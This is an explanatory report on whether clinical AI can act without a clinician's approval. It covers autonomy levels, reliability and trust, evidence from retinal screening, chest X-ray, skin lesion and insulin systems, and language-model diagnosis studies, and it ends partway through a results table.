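# Whether AI in healthcare can become fully autonomous

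## What does it mean for a clinical AI to be autonomous?

A clinical AI is autonomous if its output affects a patient's care without a clinician approving that case first. For example, an autonomous program might analyse a photograph of a patient's retina and refer her to an eye specialist without a doctor reading the image. Most medical AI is assistive, meaning that it informs or recommends, and a doctor, nurse or pharmacist makes each decision.

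Computers have advised doctors for about fifty years. Programs of the 1970s and 1980s such as MYCIN applied rules that their builders had written one by one. These programs fell out of use, partly because doctors had to retype long lists of patient details into a separate system, according to *Meeting the Moment*, a National Academy of Medicine paper on AI in diagnosis. Later systems learn patterns from data, and a few already work without a clinician's approval.

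The pressure to drop that approval comes largely from a shortage of care. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which evaluates digital health products, made the American case in a February 2026 report. Nearly half of US adults, about 120 million people, have high blood pressure, and only one in four of them has it under control, although effective and generally cheap drugs exist. Software that needs a doctor's signature for every dose change can work no faster than the doctor. But if no signature is required, a wrong dose reaches the patient without anyone checking it. How much that matters depends on how often the software is wrong and whether the people relying on it can tell.

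### Autonomy belongs to a task

It makes more sense to ask whether a clinical AI is autonomous at a particular task than whether "medical AI" as a whole is autonomous. *Meeting the Moment* describes diagnostic tools as built for a single, predetermined task. That description fits large language models, the technology behind chatbots, less well, because one model can be used to discuss almost any medical complaint. But a health service that lets software act alone still has to specify the task, such as reading one kind of image or renewing one kind of prescription.

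Even within one task, four things vary independently: which step the software performs, which patients it covers, when a human reviews the case, and who is responsible. A single label tends to hide these differences. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review of robots and AI in patient care, makes a similar point and recommends reporting a system's autonomy along four linked dimensions.

Clinical work involves gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting, and software can take over any of these steps. An automatic blood pressure cuff only gathers information. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (2026) uses some dental implant robots as examples of machines that act within a plan the dentist has already approved, while the dentist supervises and can interrupt. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*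 summarises a technical report on medical equipment that divides the work slightly differently, into generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. Under either division, deciding and acting are separate steps, so a machine can do either one while a dentist or nurse does the other.

The range of patients depends on the device's intended use, meaning the patients, setting and task for which a regulator authorises it. In 2026, the company Vara obtained certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms by itself and sends the rest to human readers, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review*. Passing a case to a clinician is called deferral. A developer can make a system autonomous on easy cases by having it defer the hard ones, so the word "autonomous" means little unless we know what share of cases the system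 defers. A product could be called autonomous whether it defers one patient in twenty or twelve in twenty.

Autonomy also depends on when a person reviews the AI's outputs. With a human in the loop, someone must approve each output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, someone monitors the outputs and can step in, but doesn't have to approve each one. The timing of that monitoring matters. A nurse who watches alerts as they arrive may stop a bad instruction in time, whereas a doctor who reads a sample of last month's decisions can only help later patients. In the dentistry framework, the main risk once a machine begins to act is supervisory neglect, meaning that the clinician has the power to interrupt the machine but fails to use it. In a third arrangement, nobody reviews the outputs at all.

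*Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, defines an autonomous system as one that makes clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator assumes the medical liability. Abramoff founded a company that sells such a system, so the definition was also a commercial commitment. But a system can lack human oversight without its creator accepting liability. A company could sell software that no doctor checks and still try, by contract, to leave the clinic liable for its mistakes.

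In *When Doctors and AI Interact*, Verdicchio and Perin (2022) argued on philosophical grounds that software can't be morally responsible because it lacks self-awareness, so the people who design, make, sell and use it must answer for what it does. They also rejected full automation in medicine, even though they granted that some systems may already be at least as accurate as professionals. They objected that attackers can tamper with the data, and that patients have a right to an explanation, which an opaque system can't give, so a doctor must take an active part in every decision. They conceded that doctors often prescribe treatments without knowing why they work, but held that a doctor can at least tell the patient what evidence there is, while neither of them can follow the reasoning inside an opaque system. A lower error rate won't change the minds of people who accept the argument from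 explanation, but for those who don't, the case for full automation depends mostly on reliability.

### The levels, and one patient taken through them

Clinicians and regulators still want a shorthand for autonomy, and most of the medical versions are based on the levels used for self-driving cars. *Levels of Autonomous Radiology* explains that the Society of Automotive Engineers grades driving from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation), according to the roles of the driver, the driving system and the other parts of the vehicle. Bitterman, Aerts and Mak applied the idea to medicine in 2020, with five levels that Verdicchio and Perin list as data presentation, clinical decision-support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation.

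*Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a short Harvard summary, calls the proposal a risk-based model. The risk depends on who monitors the patient and responds, whether a clinician is available as backup, and how narrow the medical field and patient population are. At the two lower levels, the software presents data or makes a suggestion and the clinician decides. Under conditional automation, the software acts with a clinician as backup. Under high automation, it acts without backup within a defined field, and under full automation it is no longer limited to that field.

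PHTI uses four levels and illustrates them with one task, prescribing for high blood pressure. The example patient here is a 58-year-old woman whose home readings average 152 over 94. She may need a first drug now and a higher dose in a month. She is at greater risk of a stroke if she gets too little treatment and could faint if she gets too much. Some of the drugs can also harm her kidneys or disturb her potassium levels. The table applies PHTI's levels to her, and its last column gives only the nearest match in the 2020 scheme.

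| PHTI level | What the software does | What the clinician does | Nearest level in Bitterman, Aerts and Mak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | Reads her measurements, chooses the drug, adjusts the dose | None |
| 1. Assistive | Displays her readings as a trend | Decides whether the trend calls for a drug or a new dose, and prescribes it | Data presentation |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Recommends a change and flags readings that are out of range | Approves or rejects the change before it reaches her | Clinical decision-support |
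| 3. Supervised autonomy | Tells her to change her dose, following an approved algorithm | Steps in only if she crosses a safety threshold | Conditional automation |
| 4. Full autonomy | Starts the first drug and makes every later adjustment | Nothing | High automation |

The line between assistive and autonomous AI falls between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, a patient's tablets stay the same until a clinician agrees to the change. At Level 3, she may have been on a higher dose for a week before any clinician looks at her record, and if her readings stay in range, a clinician may never look at it.

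Two things change between PHTI's Level 3 and Level 4. The supervised system at Level 3 adjusts a drug that the patient already takes. The fully autonomous system at Level 4 also starts drugs, and no clinician supervises it. Starting a drug is arguably the harder decision, since somebody has to confirm the diagnosis, ask about other illnesses and choose among several kinds of drug. Software that started treatment under a clinician's supervision would fall between the two levels, as would software that only renewed old prescriptions without supervision. The second case matters in practice because Utah's prescribing pilot began with renewals.

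There is less evidence for the higher levels of autonomy. PHTI places most products on the market at Levels 1 and 2, where randomised trials have found better adherence to guidelines and modest falls in blood pressure. For Level 3 it cites pilots of autonomous coaching programmes that lowered blood pressure, and it calls Level 4 "hypothetical". PHTI still presents the trials at the lower levels as building support for the higher ones. That inference needs care because, in a trial where a clinician approved each change, the result reflects both the software and the clinician, and can't show how many bad recommendations the clinician stopped.

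### Four meanings of "full"

The schemes define the lowest levels of autonomy in fairly similar ways but differ much more on the highest. Bitterman, Aerts and Mak define full automation as a system that can work alone in any medical setting, which they thought unlikely to be safe in the near term. PHTI's highest level only requires a system to perform one task, such as blood pressure prescribing, with no clinician overseeing it. A product could therefore reach the top of PHTI's scale and still be one level below the top of the older one.

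Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) define the highest level of autonomy in yet another way in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, a survey of AI agents for medical imaging. At that level, a system handles a whole workflow, from checking image quality to scheduling the follow-up, with minimal oversight, and a human takes over in exceptional cases. They judge that no current system fully achieves this. Because a human still takes over in exceptional cases, their highest level is close to what PHTI calls supervised autonomy, which is one level below full autonomy.

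"Autonomous" has its broadest meaning in billing rules. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes US doctors use to bill for procedures, and its *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* sorts software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. The original wording divides the autonomous category into three levels. At the lowest, the software draws a conclusion and offers options, but a physician or other qualified professional must act before anything happens. At the highest, the software initiates management, and the professional must step in to contest it. Software at the lowest level therefore counts as autonomous for billing even though a human must act first, and PHTI would probably call the same product semi-autonomous. The AMA's coding panel accepted revisions in May 2026 to clarify the three categories, according to the AMA's *CPT Appendix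 S*.

Marketing adds to the confusion. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States between August and December 2025 about "agentic" AI. The industry uses this term for software that pursues a goal through several steps with little intervention. They found no shared definition, and they concluded that systems sold as capable of autonomous action were running under near-total human oversight. A sample of 20 people, some recruited through other interviewees, can't establish how common this is across American hospitals. Still, the finding is a good reason to ask what a clinician does in a given product before believing a claim that it is autonomous.

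A clinical AI system is autonomous for a task if its output takes effect before a clinician has approved it for that patient. This simpler test avoids most disputes over the definition and leaves how closely people monitor the system as a separate question.

### Reliability

Reliability is how consistently a system performs correctly across the patients it is used on and the conditions it is used in. For software that detects a disease, researchers usually begin with sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears.

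Suppose 1,000 people take a test with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and 50 of them have the disease. The test finds 45 of the 50 and misses 5. It also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 healthy people, so only about a third of the 140 people with a positive result are ill. Which error matters more depends on what the software does alone. If it sends positives to a specialist, the specialist will catch most of the 95 false alarms, though the follow-up takes time and causes worry. If it also sends the negatives home, no one will be there to catch the 5 missed cases. A system that clears normal results by itself, as Vara's does, therefore needs very high sensitivity above all.

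Neither figure is much help in judging whether the woman with high blood pressure got the right dose. PHTI suggests measures such as the time until blood pressure is under control and the accuracy of dose adjustments. On any measure, a good average can hide poor results for some patients. Software might choose well for most patients and badly for those with kidney disease, and the developer's overall figure would then overstate how well it works at a clinic that sees many such patients.

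### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to a 1995 model of trust within organisations by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which defines trust as accepting vulnerability to another party whether or not one can monitor them. Mayer and colleagues use the term "confidence" when nothing is at risk.

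Reliance is the behaviour of following an AI's output. Trust and reliance usually occur together, but a doctor may follow a recommendation she distrusts because hospital policy requires it, and a patient may trust the software completely but forget to take the tablets.

Some philosophers think "trust" is the wrong word for machines. In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, Hatherley argues that an AI system can be reliable, and people can rely on it, but it isn't the kind of thing one can trust. The objection has some force against the 1995 model, which bases trust partly on the other party's benevolence and integrity. Lee and See adapted the idea to machines in 2004. As Wong and colleagues summarise their account, trust in automation depends on performance (whether the system can do the job), process (whether its procedures are sound) and purpose (whose interests it serves). People can judge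 software on all three without supposing that it means well, and a reader who agrees with Hatherley can take "trust" to mean willingness to rely.

Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's actual reliability. Wong and colleagues plot perceived trustworthiness against actual trustworthiness, with a diagonal line where the two match. Above the line, people trust the system too much and may follow bad advice, while below it they trust too little and discard good advice.

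Operators of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, trusted it far more than its reliability warranted. Its software failed and severely harmed patients. Wong and colleagues cite it as a case in which operators relied too heavily on automation, with no independent check and no sign of uncertainty to warn them.

Trust also has to be calibrated case by case. If the blood pressure software chooses the right dose for 97% of ordinary patients but only 75% of those with kidney disease, a doctor who trusts it equally for everybody may be about right on average and still trust it too much for the patients who most need her attention. At Level 2 she can at least take more care with them. At Level 4 she isn't there, so the trust that matters is that of the patient and of the hospital or regulator that allowed the system to run. The patient usually can't judge whether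 the dose is right, and the hospital can do so only if somebody measures the results separately for patients with kidney disease.

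## Which medical systems already act without a clinician's approval?

One of the earliest clinical AI systems to work alone examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a condition in which diabetes damages the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. Patients often notice nothing until it threatens their sight. Doctors can treat it best when they find it early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as guidelines recommend.

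IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, brings the eye examination for diabetic retinopathy into the primary care clinic. Companies have also built software that reports normal chest X-rays, software that discharges patients with harmless skin lesions, and pumps that adjust insulin every few minutes. Surgical robots are much less autonomous than these systems.

### How IDx-DR grades a retina

A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic nerve and one on the macula, the area responsible for sharp vision. Within seconds, one program checks whether the photographs are clear and properly framed, and the staff member retakes them if they aren't. A second program then looks for signs that eye doctors have long used to identify retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. It has a separate detector for each sign and combines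 their outputs into a single answer.

The software can give only two results, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018): the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or she doesn't and should return for another test in 12 months. No specialist looks at the photographs in either case. Under the label, a physician is still expected to review the result and advise the patient, so the software reads the image autonomously but a person arranges the referral.

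*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR at ten American primary care sites. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy between January and July 2017. The camera operators had no experience photographing eyes and were given four hours of training. IDx, which made the software, funded the study, but an outside firm locked the software and kept the results from IDx until the end.

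A professional photographer also examined each participant more thoroughly, with wide-angle stereo photographs and a scan of the retina's thickness. Expert readers in Wisconsin graded these images without seeing the software's results. The table covers the 852 people whose images they could grade. "Disease" here means either retinopathy that is worse than mild or swelling of the macula.

| Software's output | Disease | No disease |
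|---|---|---|
| Refer to a specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Test again in 12 months | 25 | 556 |
| Photographs not good enough | 10 | 23 |

Among the people who got a result, the software detected disease in 173 of the 198 who had it and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%.

The results beat the targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. However, the formal statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the target.

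The software could not grade 33 people, about 4%, because their photographs were too poor, and ten of them had the disease. Under the label, clinics should retest or refer such patients. If a clinic refers all of them, 183 of the 208 people with the disease (88%) are sent to a specialist. Leaving these patients ungraded therefore did not reduce safety in this trial, provided they went to the specialist. Another 40 people had no usable grade from the readers. If the readers had contradicted the software on all 40, sensitivity would still have been 80.7%.

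Most of the cases the software missed were milder disease. It flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed a threat to their sight, including all 16 with the most advanced form of retinopathy. But it missed 3 of the 19 cases in which the scan showed swelling at the centre of the macula.

Abràmoff and colleagues point out that in earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining eyes directly found only 33%, 34% or 73% of cases by the same grading scale. That comparison favours the software, but those doctors examined different patients. An almost identical version of the software had also reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory test, about ten points more than in the clinics. Abràmoff's team thinks the gap arose partly because the laboratory readers judged the same limited photographs as the software, and partly because the trial enrolled patients as they came. A hospital that relied on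 the laboratory figure would have expected the software to miss about 3 of every 100 people with disease, but in the trial it missed 13 of every 100.

### Why the FDA accepted the missed cases

On April 11, 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI it had authorised in any field of medicine. The FDA's decision summary, which the medical-software firm Innolitics has posted as *IDx-DR*, restricts the device to adults with diagnosed diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and requires the software to be used with one model of camera.

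The FDA considered a missed case the main risk. It accepted that risk because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later test may catch a case the first one missed, and because patients should still see an eye specialist every year for other conditions. The second reason is weak because the device exists largely because many patients skip that visit, and their only protection against a missed case may be the next test by the same software.

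In a separate study, operators put 24 people through the whole test procedure ten times, and the software gave the same answer every time for 23 of them. This consistency is desirable, but it suggests that if the software misses mild disease today, it would probably miss it again tomorrow. A test next year helps mainly because the disease may be more severe by then, and the trial results give some reason to expect that the software would detect it.

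The software isn't designed to screen for glaucoma, and its label warns of this. In the trial, it didn't flag 6 of the 11 people who had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, which can be a sign of the disease. But a patient who hears that her eye test was negative may well assume that her eyes are healthy.

The FDA's *TPLC* database lists one adverse event report for this type of device, from 2025, involving glaucoma and raised pressure in the eye. The entry doesn't establish that software caused harm. A single report also can't show that harm is rare, because a patient whom the software wrongly cleared may not find out for years and may never connect her loss of sight to the test.

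The manufacturer has also changed the software since the trial. The company ran version 2.3, which the FDA cleared in 2022, on data from the 2017 trial and obtained a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*. This is a sensible way to check that an update hasn't made the software worse, but it can't reveal a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the trial's patients and those clinics see now.

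### Do more patients get to a specialist?

An accurate test helps only if patients take it and act on the result. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomised 164 people aged 8 to 21 at a diabetes centre. Half had the AI examination during their visit, and the others received a referral to an eye specialist and some education about why it mattered. Within six months, all 81 people in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the others.

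Most of that difference arose because the AI group was examined with a camera at a visit they were already making, while the others had to arrange another appointment. Completion might have risen just as much if the camera had sent its pictures to a human reader elsewhere, and the paper recommends that future studies test that option.

Follow-up in the trial is harder to interpret. The software flagged 25 young people, and 16 of them (64%) then saw a specialist. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the other group, but those people had heard only that they were due for a check, whereas the 25 had heard they might have eye disease. A retina specialist who reviewed the images estimated the software's specificity at 78.9%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 were false alarms. These patients were also younger than those the FDA had cleared the software for.

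A trial in Rwanda provides a fairer comparison. Researchers screened 827 people with diabetes, and the software found that 275 needed a referral. Those people were randomly assigned to hear the AI's result immediately or to wait for a human grader. Of those who heard immediately, 51.5% went to their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI and diabetic retinopathy. The same software had flagged everyone in both groups, so the faster answer probably explains the difference. The evidence is modest because the difference was barely statistically significant and nearly half of the faster group still didn't attend.

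Studies in routine care have had similar results. Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, followed 3,745 adults at Johns Hopkins whom either a primary care doctor or the software had referred to an eye institute. AI screening was associated with more visits by patients at risk. But the study wasn't randomized, and a positive test gives a person a stronger reason to go than a routine referral does. The Rwandan and American trials also counted visits rather than eyesight saved.

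### Few clinics bill for it

AEYE Health and Eyenuk also have FDA clearance for autonomous retinal software. Eyenuk's product, EyeArt, had a pooled sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 81% across 17 studies with 162,695 examinations (Eyes On Eyecare, 2025). AEYE's product faced a stricter test than IDx-DR had, according to FDA figures reproduced by Innolitics. The lower end of the confidence interval for its sensitivity had to be at least 82%, and it was 83.3% for the version that uses one image per eye.

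American doctors can bill for such a test, but they rarely do. Eyes On Eyecare cites claims data in which the billing code for automated retinal analysis appeared 3,440 times among 154,136 records of diabetic eye imaging, or about 2%. *Study examines the use of AI based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, in Ophthalmology Times, reports that fewer than 5% of diabetic patients in a US study received any eye imaging. The study's researchers called for better awareness, cost-effectiveness and integration.

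The manufacturer of LumineticsCore reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it, according to the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Billing records could still show few tests, since a clinic may own the equipment and seldom use it, and the records miss tests for which nobody submits a claim. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the company's 2023 test of a version for a cheaper handheld camera at eight primary care sites. A lower price might increase use, but the slow uptake so far shows that a regulator's permission to work without a doctor doesn't guarantee that clinics will use a product.

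### Normal X-rays and harmless skin lesions

Retinal software gives a result for every patient whose photographs are good enough. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes the report itself only when it classifies a chest X-ray as normal with high confidence, and leaves all other X-rays to a radiologist. Oxipit obtained European certification for this use in 2022.

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compared ChestLink's readings of X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals with those of specialist chest radiologists. ChestLink wrongly classed 10 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays as normal (a sensitivity of 99.1%), and one of the 617 with critical findings (99.8%). The hospitals' original reports had a sensitivity of 72.3% for abnormal X-rays and 93.5% for critical ones. Part of that gap may be due to radiologists leaving out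 harmless findings, such as an old scar, when they knew why the patient had come.

ChestLink achieved this low error rate by deferring nearly all the X-rays. It would have reported 120 of the 429 normal X-rays on its own (28%), or 7.8% of all 1,529 X-rays. The study was also retrospective, so no patient's care depended on the software's output.

*Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner et al., 2024) tested another commercial tool at different sensitivity settings. At 99.9% sensitivity, the tool could clear 24.5% of the X-rays that showed nothing important. At 98%, it could clear 52.7%. A hospital could therefore save its radiologists about twice as much of this work by accepting 20 misses per 1,000 abnormal X-rays instead of one. The study also found that the AI's mistakes were, on average, more serious for patients than the radiologists' mistakes.

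DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, involves a similar trade-off for skin lesions. It assesses patients whom a general practitioner has urgently referred for suspected skin cancer. A staff member photographs the lesion through a magnifying lens, and DERM sorts it into a category such as melanoma or a benign growth. If DERM classifies the lesion as benign, the service may discharge the patient without a dermatologist's review.

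In *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology for skin lesion assessment* (2023), Thomas, Hyde and colleagues studied DERM at two NHS hospitals. Some of them worked for the company that makes DERM. Among 8,571 lesions with a confirmed outcome, sensitivity for melanoma ranged from 95% to 100%, depending on the hospital and the software version. The newer version classified 15% to 31% of cases as suitable for discharge. At 95% sensitivity, DERM would miss one melanoma in 20. Missing a melanoma is worse than missing mild retinopathy, because a melanoma can spread before anyone looks at it again.

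DERM received European certification in the highest risk class in 2025. That year, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, allowed the NHS to use it for three years while researchers collect more evidence, including better data on people with black or brown skin. It is still unclear whether the software is equally reliable for every patient who may receive its all-clear.

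### Insulin pumps and a surgical robot

Automated insulin delivery is older than most of these products, with the first system approved by the FDA in 2016. It also has a stronger claim to autonomy, because it treats patients as well as assessing them. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin throughout the day, but too much can cause unconsciousness or death. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a program predicts where the level is heading, and a pump adjusts the insulin dose without a clinician's approval.

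Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) randomised 168 people in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. Two-thirds used an automated system, and the rest used a pump and sensor without automatic control. The automated group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61% of the day to 71%, while the other group's stayed at 59%, a difference of more than two and a half hours a day.

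These insulin pumps mostly use feedback control, the principle behind a thermostat, rather than software that learned to recognise disease from examples. If the program gives slightly too little insulin, it corrects the dose after the next glucose readings. A clinician sets the limits it works within, and the pump can return to a preset rate if the sensor fails. The system isn't fully automatic, because the patient usually has to tell it about meals.

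Feedback makes an autonomous system safer only if it measures the right thing and arrives before the harm does. If software set the doses for the woman with high blood pressure from the previous section, her home readings would give her some protection, because they would eventually show whether a new dose was working. But blood pressure drugs can take weeks to have their full effect, and the cuff can't detect damage to her kidneys.

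Autonomy in surgery is much less advanced. The robots in today's operating theatres mostly follow a surgeon's hand movements. *SRT-H: A hierarchical framework for autonomous surgery via language-conditioned imitation learning* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that works alone, trained on recordings of people operating on pig gallbladders. One part of its software processes the camera image and issues short instructions in words, including corrections when something goes wrong, and another part turns each instruction into movements.

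The robot then had to clip the duct and artery that connect to the gallbladder and cut each one between the clips, a sequence of 17 steps. It succeeded on all eight gallbladders in the main test without human help, though more slowly than a surgeon. The organs came from dead animals, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. Eight successes in a row are also statistically compatible with a failure rate of nearly one in three. The experiment shows that a robot can complete a delicate phase of an operation and recover from its own mistakes, but not that it would be safe in a living patient.

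### How far does this carry over to language models?

The systems that clinics use all perform narrow tasks, such as detecting more than mild disease in a retina or calculating how much insulin to give now. Their patients have already been selected, through a diagnosis of diabetes or an urgent referral. The input has a standard form that people or software can check. For example, IDx-DR rejects blurred photographs, and an insulin pump can detect a lost sensor signal. When a system can't reach a decision, there is a safe alternative, usually a specialist.

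Language models that diagnose whatever a patient brings to them lack most of this. If a man types that he has felt tired for a month, the cause could be poor sleep, anaemia, depression, heart failure or cancer, and the model has to decide what to ask before it can decide anything else. Zhu and colleagues describe a medical agent as never observing the patient's condition directly and having to keep refining an estimate from incomplete evidence. IDx-DR can reject a bad photograph, but no equally simple check can show that the man forgot to mention his weight loss.

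Testing also becomes much harder as a model covers more diseases. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that they needed 149 people with disease to test the sensitivity of one yes-or-no answer. Testing a model to the same standard on 100 diseases would take about 14,900 patients, and many diseases are too rare for ten clinics to find 149 patients.

Referral is also a weaker safeguard for a general-purpose model than for IDx-DR. An unnecessary visit to an eye specialist does little harm to a person with diabetes, since she should have one every year anyway. If a general-purpose model sent every uncertain case to a doctor, it might refer most of its patients and save little work. If it referred fewer, it would have to judge correctly which complaints can wait, and it couldn't rely on disease progressing slowly, which helped persuade the FDA to accept the cases IDx-DR misses.

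Language models may diagnose well, but the record of retinal software is poor evidence that they can do so alone. PHTI reported that no FDA-cleared product handled blood pressure prescribing without oversight, even though that task is far narrower than diagnosis.

Developers can apply the successful design to a language model by limiting what it can do. The model might talk to patients freely but be able to take only one action, such as renewing a prescription for a drug the patient already takes, and pass everything else to a clinician. It would then have the narrow question, selected patients and fallback of the successful systems. The input remains the weak point because patients can say anything to the model. A patient who asks for more tablets may mention in passing that she has fainted twice, and the model has to recognise that her request is no longer routine.

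## Can AI alone match or beat doctors at clinical work?

Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla think that autonomous AI will probably provide better medical care than doctors who use AI. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. They limit the claim to cognitive work, not surgery or childbirth. They name five tasks at which language models already rival or outperform doctors: getting the relevant information from a patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.

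Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes a forecast that superior autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". The forecasters also claim that a doctor who checks a better AI's work will tend to make that work worse. The AMA and the American College of Physicians disagree and want AI to stay in a supporting role.

Three of the *JAMA* essay's four authors have a financial interest in its subject. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which offers primary care using AI. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and in OpenAI, whose o3 model produced two of the essay's main results. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* reports that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with its own healthcare companies. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replied that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what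 they recommend. He would welcome a rebuttal from someone with no such interest, but he considers the essay's central claim entirely possible. These interests are a good reason to look closely at the studies the essay cites, but they don't make the results wrong.

*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) summarises several weaknesses that the proponents acknowledge in their own case. Most of the evidence comes from simulated patients. A few recent studies found doctors as good as AI or better, for instance at diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm disorder and recognising cases with unusual features. Language models also remain unpredictable when testers try to make them fail. The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the claim "remains unproven" because none of the studies took place in real-world medicine (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*).

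### Diagnosing from a written case

Some of the most striking results come from testing AI on a series of case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each report presents a real, difficult case from Massachusetts General Hospital, an expert's reasoning towards a diagnosis, and then the actual diagnosis. Researchers have used these cases to test diagnostic software since the late 1950s.

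*Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) tested o3, a model that reasons in steps before answering, on 377 medical cases. The model put the right diagnosis first in 60% of cases and in its top ten in 84%. For comparison, the paper cites 20 doctors who put the right diagnosis first in 24% of cases and in their top ten in 45%.

Those doctors took part in an earlier study, *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023). They were American specialists in internal medicine with a median of nine years' experience, and they worked on 302 cases from the same series. According to Medical Economics, the *JAMA* essay gives their score as 15.9%. That is probably their score from memory, because the 24% is for doctors who could freely search the internet and medical references.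 Since doctors can look things up at work, 24% is the fairer figure to compare with o3's 60%.

The comparison has other flaws. The two sets of cases only partly overlap, and another language model marked o3's answers. Buckley's team found that this model agreed with doctors' scoring 86% of the time. Some of the cases may also have been in o3's training data. But differences between the cases or errors in the marking are unlikely to explain a gap of 36 percentage points. The doctors also had the scans and laboratory tables, while o3 worked from text.

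Scores on these cases have risen quickly. In a test by McDuff's team, a Google model put the right diagnosis first in 29% of cases. A year later, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) reported that OpenAI's o1-preview did so in 52% of 143 cases. The version published in *Science* in 2026 added 76 cases from a real emergency department. At triage, when the least is known about a patient, the OpenAI model's diagnosis was exact or very close in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for the doctors.

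OpenAI has since replaced both o1-preview and o3, so these results may understate what current models can do. In a later version of their paper, Buckley and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.4 on patients whose doctors had investigated them at length without finding a unifying diagnosis. Working from a summary letter, the model named the right disease or gene for 13 of the 26 patients whose diagnosis a national research network later confirmed. It also named the suspected diagnosis for 33 of another 46 patients whose diagnosis the network had not confirmed.

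In all these tests, though, somebody had already examined the patient, decided which facts mattered and written them down. Buckley and colleagues measured how much o3 depended on this by revealing each case one event at a time. After the first event, which might be the patient's first symptoms at home, o3's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in only 27% of cases. That figure rose by 29 percentage points by the fifth event. When they gave o3 only the images and tables, it put the right diagnosis first in 19% of cases. They warn that these cases are highly curated and that careless use of them can overstate how well AI would diagnose real patients.

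### Choosing the questions and tests

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Microsoft researchers (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tried to remove some of that help by turning 304 cases from the same journal into a game. The player starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions or orders tests. A second language model, which has the full case file, releases a finding only if the player asks for it, and makes up a plausible result for any test the real patient never had. The player can name a diagnosis only once, and the researchers add up the cost of the tests and visits.

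Microsoft's system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, has one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, the second picks tests, the third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth vetoes expensive tests that would add little information, and the fifth checks the others for mistakes. The researchers held back the 56 most recent cases as a final test, partly because many of them were published after the models' training ended.

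| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Orchestrator with o3 | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| Orchestrator with o3, set for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

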